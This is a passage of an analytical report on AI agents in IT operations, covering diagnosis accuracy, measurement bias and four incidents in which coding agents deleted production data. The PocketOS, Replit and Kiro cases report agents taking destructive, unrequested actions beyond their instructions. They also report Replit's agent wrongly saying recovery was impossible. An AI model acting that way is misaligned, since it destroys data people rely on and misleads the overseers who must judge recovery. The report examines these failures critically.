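Diviner's results also vary with the type of fault. It found the exact cause in 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network failures, 40% of failures caused by code, 30% of memory leaks and similar resource shortages, and 25% of failures caused by experiments on users. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to missing evidence, such as a record of which users were in an experiment at the time. The fault in the checkout example, a new version that uses up database connections, would count as either a code failure or a resource shortage.

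Half of the investigations reached a conclusion within about 15 minutes. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced engineer may be faster on a familiar failure, and that a correct diagnosis is of little use once someone has restored the service. Meta has therefore begun running the agent on early alerts, before the problem is serious enough to call an engineer. In matched incidents, this made the agent's output available about half an hour earlier, though that doesn't mean anyone read it earlier.

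Two other company-reported figures are much higher. *KRCA* (2026) describes an agent at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that helps diagnose more than 2,000 alerts a day. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it correctly identified both the service at fault and the type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. The engineers responsible for each service established the true cause in a review after the incident.

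*OpsAgent* (2025) reports that its agent, which used a fairly small open model, correctly diagnosed 84% of 10,492 incidents over 53 days at Lenovo. Roughly 70% of the incidents were routine, such as a full disk, and the agent diagnosed 97% of those correctly. These figures imply that it was right on only about 54% of the rest. That lower figure is more relevant to deciding whether to rely on such an agent for an unfamiliar outage.

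These rates don't show that the agents at Kuaishou and Lenovo are better than Meta's. An agent can correctly name the service and type of failure, such as "database, slow queries", without identifying the exact mechanism, which Meta's measure requires. The mix of incidents also differs. A company whose agent handles many simple faults, such as full disks, will report higher accuracy than one where scripts already deal with them.

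### What people do with the answers

An accuracy rate doesn't show how engineers use a diagnosis. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes an incident at an unnamed company in which an agent gave the engineer on call three possible causes in order of likelihood. The engineer checked them in turn and found that the first two were wrong and the third, a database synchronisation fault, was right. This case would count as a failure if the company scored only the agent's first answer and as a success if it scored all three. Neither score would include the time the engineer spent ruling out the wrong causes.

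The engineer in this case didn't accept the top answer just because the agent had ranked it first. We can't judge how common that is from one case chosen for publication. Ghosh and colleagues report an acceptance rate for updates to Diviner's diagnostic procedures, not for diagnoses during an incident. The people responsible for those procedures approved 90% of the updates that reached them, all of which had already passed automatic tests.

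A company can also count how often people still ask for human help. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes a chat assistant for users and operators of Tencent's data platform. The company reports that over seven days, 33.5% of queries to the assistant ended without a support ticket. Some of those users may have given up or asked a colleague, and the absence of a ticket doesn't show that the advice was right.

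Other deployed agents assist after a person has taken over. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) presents Vigil, which joins support conversations once they have reached a human analyst. Its developers note that during an outage, the first useful workaround often appears in such a conversation, which an agent that answers only new queries can't access. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes adding an agent to a production workflow that previously had no automation. The developers hoped their approach would encourage engineers to share what they know instead of competing with it. One question was whether an agent that looks for gaps after an incident makes the written repair instructions more specific. More specific instructions would help the next engineer even when the agent is unavailable.

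### First-hand accounts of agents that make changes

Accounts of agents that repair production systems on their own are less systematic. *Deploy, Calibrate, Monitor, Heal -- No Human Required* (2026) describes an agent that maintains Elasticsearch, a widely used search database, without human approval. Its developers report 300 successful runs, averaging about 30 tool calls and two and a half minutes each. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failures. The agent can start a run every five minutes, so 300 runs could take as little as 25 hours.

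An earlier version of this agent could carry out only predefined repairs. Resolving one 18-hour outage required finding old data from another database on the host machine's disk, which the agent could not inspect. The developers then gave the next version access to the host and let the model choose its own repairs. This was a reasonable response, but it greatly increased the damage a wrong command could do.

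In *running a rack with an ai copilot*, an undated post on a personal website, an operator describes inheriting about a dozen physical servers and several dozen virtual machines. The documentation was fragmentary, and only a predecessor remembered the reasons for some choices. The operator now has Claude Code build, run and investigate these systems, including creating virtual machines and opening firewall ports.

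This is a user's testimonial, so it shows that people delegate such work but not how common or safe it is. It also describes a situation in which supervision is especially hard, because an engineer who inherited a system without good documentation may know less about it than the agent has just read. That engineer would then have little basis for refusing a change, even a firewall change that the system's builder could recognise as out of place.

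### Why a faster repair may prove little

Companies often justify an agent by how much sooner they restore service with it, but the incidents where they use it may have been easier to fix anyway. Suppose the agent has no effect on repair time, and simple incidents take 20 minutes to repair while hard ones take two hours. If engineers use the agent mostly on simple incidents, because those are the ones it can handle, average repair time could still be shorter with the agent than without it.

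| | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple incidents (20 minutes each) | 50 | 10 |
| Hard incidents (120 minutes each) | 10 | 30 |
| Average time to repair | 37 minutes | 95 minutes |

The company could truthfully report that repairs were 61% faster with the agent, even though the agent saved no time. To measure the agent's effect, the company would need to compare similar incidents handled with and without it.

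*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes an agent for network operations that, according to its developers, resolves incidents about a hundred times faster than traditional processes run by people. The figure applies to well-understood types of incident, and the agent gets full control of a type only after the instructions for it have worked repeatedly. A machine that follows tested instructions at once will nearly always be faster than a person who has to wake up and log in. An ordinary script might be just as fast, so it would be a fairer comparison.

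Comparing the same company before and after it adopts an agent removes some of these differences but introduces others. Tencent introduced its assistant in September 2025, and *SiriusHelper* reports that support tickets fell by about 20.8%, adjusted for growth in overall demand. This adjustment can't account for other improvements to the platform in the same months.

Meta's figures for Diviner vary widely with the comparison. Across a fixed set of several thousand incidents, the median time from detection to mitigation was roughly two-thirds lower with Diviner than without it. The reduction was about 52% among teams whose specialists had written diagnostic procedures for the agent, and between 0 and 10% among teams that hadn't.

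Ghosh and colleagues see the gap between the two groups of teams as a sign that written expertise makes the agent more useful. That may be right, but teams that write procedures may also have more staff or better monitoring, and writing down how to diagnose a failure can help engineers even if the agent never runs. The 95% interval for the 52% figure, from 45.7% to 57.9%, describes how much the result could vary by chance, not how much of the difference is due to the agent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is observational and that differences in adoption, staffing and types of incident could have contributed.

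The estimated engineering effort before mitigation fell by only about 15%. A company that wants to shorten outages might care most about the 52% figure, but the 15% is more relevant to one that hopes to need fewer people on call.

### A controlled test of one claim

In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) argue that most claims about such agents are untestable because nobody has compared the same incidents with the agent switched on and off. They provide software for running controlled tests on Kubernetes and use it to check a claim about their own agent, Emily.

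Emily keeps notes on past incidents and retrieves similar ones when a new incident begins. In a month of production records, incidents for which it found relevant notes went 19% better than the others. The researchers realised that this comparison was biased, because Emily could find relevant notes only for the kinds of incident it had handled before, which were likely to be the ones it was good at.

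They therefore injected the same faults repeatedly, with retrieval on in half of the runs and off in the rest. They scored each run from 0 to 1, giving 0.2 for detecting the fault, 0.3 for naming its cause, 0.3 for repairing it, and 0.2 for causing no new problems. Before starting, they wrote down which results would count as support for the claim. The main test used three faults, with 20 runs per fault in each condition.

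| Fault | Average with notes | Average without notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entry in a stored credential | 0.863 | 0.805 | +0.058 |
| Processor limit set too low | 0.682 | 0.592 | +0.091 |
| Misconfigured health check | 0.858 | 0.889 | −0.032 |
| All three | 0.801 | 0.762 | +0.039 |

Only the result for the missing credential entry was statistically significant. The overall gain of 3.9 points could have been due to chance. This was a mixed result under the rules the researchers had set themselves, so they put off any larger investment in collecting notes.

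The processor-limit fault shows how small samples can mislead. The notes appeared to raise the score by 0.17 with three runs per condition and by 0.09 with 20, but with 40 runs the score was 0.03 lower with the notes than without them.

Notes can also do harm. Many of the notes Emily retrieved for the processor fault described memory shortages, because notes on the two kinds of incident use similar words. Emily then tended to raise the memory limit, which doesn't help a service that lacks processor time.

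The test doesn't fully explain the original 19%. That figure came from production incidents, whereas the controlled test used three injected faults on a test cluster, so the two differed in more than the selection of incidents. The test also switched off only Emily's notes, leaving the agent running, so it can't show whether a team with the agent does better than a team without one. Odmark and colleagues say the field lacks this comparison.

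A company could make that comparison on its own incidents. Diviner only gives advice, so Meta could, for example, withhold its report from the responders in a random half of minor incidents and compare how long the two halves took. Bono's report on a Microsoft trial with security analysts shows that a company can run a randomised test of an agent in operational work. Withholding help during severe outages, which matter most, would be harder to justify, so the result might not apply to them.

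### What practitioners say

Surveys can cover what logs miss, such as how long people spend checking an agent's work and whether they have stopped using it after a bad experience. There is little evidence on operations. According to Anthropic's summary, a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. Jarmak cites a 2026 study that built an account of trust from interviews with 18 practitioners and tested it in a Microsoft survey with 368 responses. Both studies concern agents or trust in general, so they can't show how many operations teams let an agent change production without approval.

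Jarmak also warns that nearly all the experimental evidence on oversight in the review predates agents that work for long periods. In those experiments, people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. An engineer's general level of trust may therefore be a poor predictor of how carefully they check a particular action. The same person might examine a database deletion closely and approve a restart without reading it.

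People's accounts of how they oversee agents seem to differ from what logs record, although the evidence comes from different people doing different work. The six practitioners interviewed for ARGUS said that they questioned recommended fixes, while users of Claude Code have approved 93% or more of its permission prompts. Claude identified human involvement in 73% of tool calls, which seems to give some support to Pan and colleagues' finding that people supervise most agents, but a transcript can contain a person's message even when nobody is steering the agent.

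To find out whether engineers supervise agents as closely as they believe, researchers would need to survey engineers and examine the same engineers' logs. They could ask how often an agent had changed a production system without approval in the past month, how often the engineer had refused a change, and how long a typical check took. The logs would record the first two and could help estimate the third.

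## Reports of incidents in production

Incident reports can show how a serious mistake unfolds, which logs and surveys of everyday use rarely do. Someone has traced the mistake from the request to the recovery and found details that a benchmark designer might never think of, such as an old access token in an unrelated file. The people who write these reports usually have something at stake. For example, a founder with angry customers and the founder's supplier each have reason to stress the other's faults.

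Public records are detailed enough to reconstruct four cases from 2025 and 2026. In each, at least one side says an agent deleted something that people were using.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent came with Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

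The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it came across credentials that didn't match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions. The API didn't require confirmation, and the production database was gone in nine seconds.

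Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the agent's written instructions included rules against destructive commands. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before it ran commands, so we can't tell whether someone approved the command or the agent ran it without asking.

Crane noticed almost at once and contacted Railway within ten minutes, but recovery took much longer. According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups seemed to have been lost too. He restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The restored database was also missing some of his newer customers, who were still paying for the software.

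Many early reports therefore described three months of lost data, which matched what Crane knew on Saturday but turned out to be wrong. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed this to ABC News. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway also wrote that the customer had all its data back. Since both sides agree, we can safely conclude that PocketOS lost access to the data for more than 30 hours but did not lose the data.

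Crane and Cooper both say the restore took 30 minutes, counting from when they got in touch, not from the deletion. The restore couldn't undo the trouble on Saturday, and PocketOS presumably still had to combine the recovered records with everything people had entered since.

Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the data came from "disaster backups", which Railway keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, in addition to the backups that customers schedule. The deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Crane therefore spent a day believing that recent backups no longer existed, and Railway's staff couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

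Other customers may not get the same recovery. In a Railway forum thread, *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, an employee told a customer that Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours but otherwise doesn't back up volumes automatically. Another customer accidentally deleted part of a production database and had no backup in the dashboard. A reply in docrocket-mad's thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, said that Railway could do nothing without configured backups. The customer then cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. Crane's complaint had more than 6.8 million views, which may have helped him get attention that an ordinary support request wouldn't.

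Crane and Railway also disagree about whether tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over everything. Abdelwahab answered that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but that the token in this incident covered the whole account. He admitted that the page for creating tokens didn't make the difference clear. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. However, Crane needed a token only for managing domains, and none of the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of action, so a token for the production project would probably still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume.

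After the incident, Railway made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the website already were, and began delaying the deletion of backups. Both changes work however badly an agent behaves, and 48 hours would have been more than enough time for Crane. Railway also promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

Some of Railway's other measures are less relevant. Its Guardrails feature lets administrators forbid certain actions, but the two policies available at the time restricted public web domains and network proxies, so neither would have stopped a volume deletion. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection for AI tools, because it offers only predefined operations. However, an agent can still apply one of those operations to the wrong object.

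*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), published in the following days, mentions no public response from Cursor or Anthropic.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community of more than 100,000 people learning to work with data. In early 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. According to *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published as alexeyondata, he planned to move the existing pages first, then move the domain settings, then set up the new version under a separate address, and switch visitors over only when everything worked.

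Grigorev departed from this caution to save money. The new site could share a private network and an access server with DataTalks.Club's course platform, so he wouldn't have to pay for a second of each. Claude advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Grigorev called the decision his first mistake in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

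The second mistake arose because Grigorev had moved to a new laptop and left Terraform's state file, which records the resources it manages, on his old computer. Without this file, Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began to create duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude Code to clean up. The old state file, which listed the production system, was back in place when the agent ran Terraform's command to delete everything in the file. The command removed the network, the services and a database holding two and a half years of course records, along with the database's snapshots.

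Grigorev got the data back within about a day with help from AWS support, so AWS must have held a copy that he couldn't reach himself. He now pays 10% more for AWS because he had to buy a more expensive support plan to get that help quickly.

Reading Terraform's plan could have exposed the mistake. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, quotes Grigorev as admitting that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent". He had let it make and carry out the changes from start to finish, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

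Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he told Rootly that he knew the course platform so well that applying changes to it felt natural. Research has found automation complacency in experts too, and Grigorev's familiarity with the platform may have made the plan seem less worth reading. Recklessness by the agent alone doesn't explain the incident. Claude ran the disastrous command, but it had advised him at the start to keep the two sites separate. If he had done so, the cleanup would probably not have touched the course platform.

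### Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit, which hosts applications that its customers build by chatting with an agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent changed live systems without permission and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

The deletion occurred during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production. Replit's platform evidently didn't enforce the freeze, since the deletion went through. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, and the freeze depended on the agent following that instruction.

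According to Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that the data was permanently lost. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned the data or overwritten it while rebuilding. An agent that has just broken a system is a poor source on whether anyone can repair it, so it makes sense to try the documented recovery methods or ask the provider before giving up.

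Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which users could plan and chat without the agent changing anything. Separate databases should keep a careless command during development from reaching customers' records, though an agent can still damage its test data.

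### AWS Cost Explorer

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at AWS, citing unnamed sources. The Decoder summarises the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers couldn't use the affected system for 13 hours.

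The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers involved hadn't needed a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires. Several employees described another recent outage involving a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the company said the "user" was an AWS employee. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the involvement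 of AI tools was a coincidence.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment or give a different duration, although it calls the event brief. The newspaper's sources also said the permissions were too broad. The outage required both a decision to delete the environment and a role that allowed the deletion, so the explanation "user error, not AI" leaves out one of the causes.

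As Amazon says, an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but we don't know whether an engineer would have thought deletion a sensible way to make the change. Deleting and recreating an environment is often an acceptable shortcut in staging, where nobody depends on it. An engineer who knew that customers were using this one might have looked for another way.

It's also unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion. If Kiro was running with its default settings, the engineer must have authorised the action. If not, someone had already allowed Kiro to act without asking. The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work "without intervention" suggests the second possibility.

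Accounts of the other outage conflict over which part of Amazon it affected. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within the company, so Amazon was not disputing that there had been an outage.

AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access and given its staff more training. Peer review makes sense under either explanation, since a second person might question an overly broad role or a plan to delete a live environment.

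### Amazon's shopping site

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week of March 2026. In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours.

For a meeting about the incidents, the company prepared an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that the reference was deleted before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, also wrote that the company hadn't fully established good practices for using generative AI.

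Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error, and added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The company hasn't said publicly whether this was the six-hour outage, which it blamed at the time on a software deployment.

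An agent can therefore contribute to an outage without running any commands. The engineer in this case had full control over the action and still made a change based on bad advice, so limiting the agent to read-only access would not have helped. Anyone who opened the wiki page and saw its date would have noticed that it was old, but the engineer may have seen only the agent's conclusion.

Reports also conflict on what Amazon did next. Fortune (2026) reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied adding approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, then described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that would require engineers to document every change and get two reviews. Amazon's denial and NDTV's account could both be true if the stricter rules applied to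 all changes, including those made without AI.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, complains that Amazon's communications have moved from "informing" to "coping". In both rebuttals, Amazon assigns the cause to a person. In February, it said that AI wasn't the cause and didn't describe what Kiro did. In March, it admitted that an AI tool gave inaccurate advice but said little more about it. Readers therefore learn little about how the tool and the person influenced each other.

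### Comparing the four deletions

| Case | What the agent was doing | Access it used | What failed to stop it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Routine work in staging | Account-wide token from an unrelated file | Written rules for the agent | Provider restored the data two days later |
| DataTalks.Club | Cleaning up duplicate resources | Owner's AWS access, through Terraform | A plan that nobody checked closely enough | AWS support helped restore the data in about a day |
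| Replit | Building an application | Direct access to the live database | A freeze that the platform didn't enforce | User's own rollback, which the agent had called impossible |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Making changes for an engineer | Engineer's role, broader than intended | No second approval | Service returned after 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |

There is no sign in any of these cases that a person wanted the agent to delete a production system. Grigorev asked for a deletion, but only of duplicates. In UnderSpecBench, agents often acted on a plausible object without checking that the user meant it, and the DataTalks.Club case looks similar. The PocketOS agent overstepped further, because its task didn't call for deleting anything.

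In all three cases of data loss, the data was recovered, although people at first had good reason to think the loss was permanent. These cases don't show that deleted data can usually be recovered. Two of the three owners depended on copies that they hadn't arranged for and couldn't access themselves, and a company with a less helpful provider might have lost everything.

All four cases involved general coding agents working with a person's access, or with a token a person had left on a computer. None involved the operations agents from AWS or Microsoft, which can't delete resources. Their absence is what we'd expect if the ban on deletion works, but it's weak evidence that those agents are safer overall. They are newer, AWS's agent couldn't change live resources until August 2026, and a mistaken restart is much less likely to make the news than a deleted database.

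### Why a confession isn't evidence of motive

After the deletion at PocketOS, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as the agent's testimony, "on the record, in writing". Replit's agent similarly wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and called its deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part".

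The model generates these statements when a user asks for an explanation. It works from the conversation so far, which includes the question, the standing rules and the log of commands, and doesn't look up a stored record of its reasons. If an angry user asks why the agent broke rules that appear in the conversation, the model is likely to apologize and go through them one by one, whatever led to the deletion. A different model would probably write much the same confession given the same conversation, even though it had deleted nothing.

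Railway's records confirm the deletion that the agent confessed to, and Crane confirms that nobody requested it. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such a guess would explain the command, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the model may have been following a familiar pattern for fixing credentials without considering the environment at all.

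In its PocketOS confession, the agent also overstates its fault. The rule it quotes prohibits destructive *git* commands, such as overwriting a repository's history, unless the user asks for them. A reasonable person would apply the same caution to a database volume, but the quoted rule doesn't mention one. A careful investigator would have noticed this gap, because it suggests a practical improvement to the instructions. The agent admits to everything without mentioning it.

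"Panic" is an even less informative explanation. The logs could show that a destructive command followed queries that returned nothing, but they couldn't show an emotion. A team that accepts this explanation might try to calm the agent with reassuring instructions instead of finding out why the queries came back empty.

What the agent wrote before it ran the command is somewhat better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because it wasn't written to account for a disaster. But it may still leave out what influenced the choice. A team could learn more from repeated trials. It could rebuild the staging environment with harmless data, give the agent the same task 50 times, and count how often it deletes the volume. It could then change one detail, such as labelling the volume as production, and count again. If the label made no difference, confusion between staging and production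 would be a much less likely explanation.

An apology also doesn't prevent the next mistake, because it doesn't retrain the model and isn't carried into a new session unless the harness saves a note.

### A similar deletion by a person

Human operators were deleting the wrong databases long before AI agents were. Late in the evening of 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, was trying to repair a secondary copy of the company's main database. He meant to empty the data directory on the secondary server but ran the command on the primary one. He stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted most of about 300 gigabytes of data.

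GitLab then discovered that several of its backup methods hadn't been working. It restored the database from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier, and permanently lost the changes made in between, such as comments and new accounts. In that respect the outcome was worse than at PocketOS, which got its data back.

The GitLab case is a useful test of two claims Abdelwahab makes about people and agents. He argues that a person knows that production and staging mean different things, while an agent often doesn't. The GitLab engineer knew the difference between his two servers but still confused them. Abdelwahab also argues that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and can make things worse. The engineer did stop at once, which saved a small part of the data. The PocketOS deletion can't be used to test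 this second claim, because a single request did all the damage.

The same protections would have helped in both cases, including a confirmation step that names the server or volume, a delay before deletion, and tested backups. Amazon's point that any tool or manual action could cause the same problem is therefore fair, but agents may still make such mistakes more often than people do for the same amount of work. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, but it did not publish the figures needed to check this.

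### What collections of incidents can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database includes PocketOS as incident 1469, and its *Railway API* page lists three reports for that incident. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news, and the data-security company Cyera has gathered 188 cases. These collections are useful for finding out what can go wrong and for writing realistic tests.

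None of these collections can provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how much work agents did without an incident. If a collection contains 20 deletions of production databases in a year, the rate is one in 50,000 if agents carried out a million operations tasks that year, but one in five million if they carried out 100 million. The number of cases can also double because twice as many people use agents.

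The cases that get reported are also unusual. A deletion is sudden and easy to understand, and a founder with a large following can make it widely known within a day. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all publicised their own cases. Most companies have good reasons to stay silent, and AWS's outage became public only because employees talked to a newspaper. Less visible harm, such as a restart that loses some customers' shopping baskets, may never become known outside the company, and people inside it may not connect the loss with the agent.

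Near misses usually go unrecorded too. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, told Nolan that an AI assistant had written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's production database. The team didn't release it. Such a near miss could teach other teams as much as an outage, because it shows which check worked, but collections built from news stories would rarely include it.

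One famous case also leads people to notice others. A few days after reading about Replit, Vanlightly came across a report that Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted a user's files. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee publicly admitted a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to prevent this. These cases show that PocketOS wasn't the first to have such trouble, but an equally thorough search might find just as many complaints about a rival to Cursor.

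Errors can also enter as a story passes from one outlet to the next. Leib's article describes Cursor as Railway's product, although the two companies are separate. The summary in OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized". But according to the Financial Times's sources, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and according to Amazon, the engineer's role was too broad. The summary also attributes both disputed outages to AWS. A count of "unauthorised actions by AI agents" based on such summaries would include a detail that neither side reported. Three articles about the same incident also aren't independent confirmations if they all rely on one founder's post.

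Cloud providers are in the best position to calculate a real rate. With its new 48-hour delay, for example, Railway could count the API deletions that customers reverse and compare those made by agents with those made by people. A reversed deletion isn't always a mistake, but the comparison would include cases that never make the news. Railway might not currently be able to tell the two groups apart. The agent at PocketOS used an ordinary token, and Abdelwahab says the API treated its request the same as one from a person's command line or an automated script.
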